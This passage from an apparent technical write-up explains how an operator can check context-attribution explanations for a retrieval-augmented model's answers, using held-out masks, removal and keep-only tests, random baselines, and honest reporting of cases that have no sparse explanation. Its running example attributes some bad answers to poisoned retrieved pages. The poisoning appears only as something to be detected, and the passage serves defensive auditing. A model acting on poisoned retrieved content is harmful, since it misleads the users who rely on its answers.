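The operator cannot know in advance whether an answer has few causes, but can test each explanation afterwards. The first test is how well the surrogate predicts the results on held-out masks. With ten masks, a useless surrogate's predictions still correlate above 0.55 with the results in about one audit in 20. Ten masks can therefore expose most useless surrogates but cannot reliably tell a fair one from a good one. The staged plan in the previous section had no held-out masks. Adding ten to each of its 568 LASSO audits takes 5,680 passes, which the operator could free up by dropping two of the 11 full ProxySPEX searches.

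The staged plan already includes the other two tests. The first removes the named passages, the second keeps only those passages, and each takes one pass. Together they have four possible outcomes.

| After removing the named passages, the answer | With only the named passages, the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| disappears | remains | The named passages caused it |
| remains | remains | A duplicate, or the model's own knowledge, can replace them |
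| disappears | disappears | The answer also needs passages that are not on the list |
| remains | disappears | The list misses the main causes, or the cause is spread out |

A list can be incomplete even when its results match the first row. In the parity example, a list might contain only passage 1. Removing that passage leaves two, so the answer disappears. Keeping only that passage leaves one, so the answer remains. The list passes both tests although it omits two of the three causes.

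Answers that a person has confirmed as bad are worth some further comparisons. The operator can remove 19 random sets of other passages, each with about the same total length as the named passages. If the named passages were no different from these sets, they would cause the largest drop only one time in 20. The operator can also repeat the removal and keep-only tests with neutral text in place of the deleted passages, to check whether the result depends on the kind of ablation. These comparisons take 21 passes per answer, so the 72 bad answers in the running example need 1,512 passes, or 1.5% of the daily budget.

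If an explanation still fails these tests after the more extensive searches, the operator should report "no sparse explanation found". Leaving such cases out would inflate the shares of the causes that were identified. Suppose poisoned pages caused 40 of the 72 bad answers, other identifiable passages caused 12, and 20 have no sparse explanation. An operator who counted only the explained cases would attribute 77% of the failures to poisoned pages, although the evidence supports only 56%.

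The report is more useful if it states what the operator has ruled out. Running leave-one-out on the 20 unexplained answers takes 4,020 passes and shows the largest effect of any single deletion. The staged plan has already measured the effect of removing the whole context. If removing the whole context has a large effect but every single deletion has a small one, the cause is in the context but is duplicated or spread out. If both effects are small, the operator should examine the question, the system prompt and the model's training instead.
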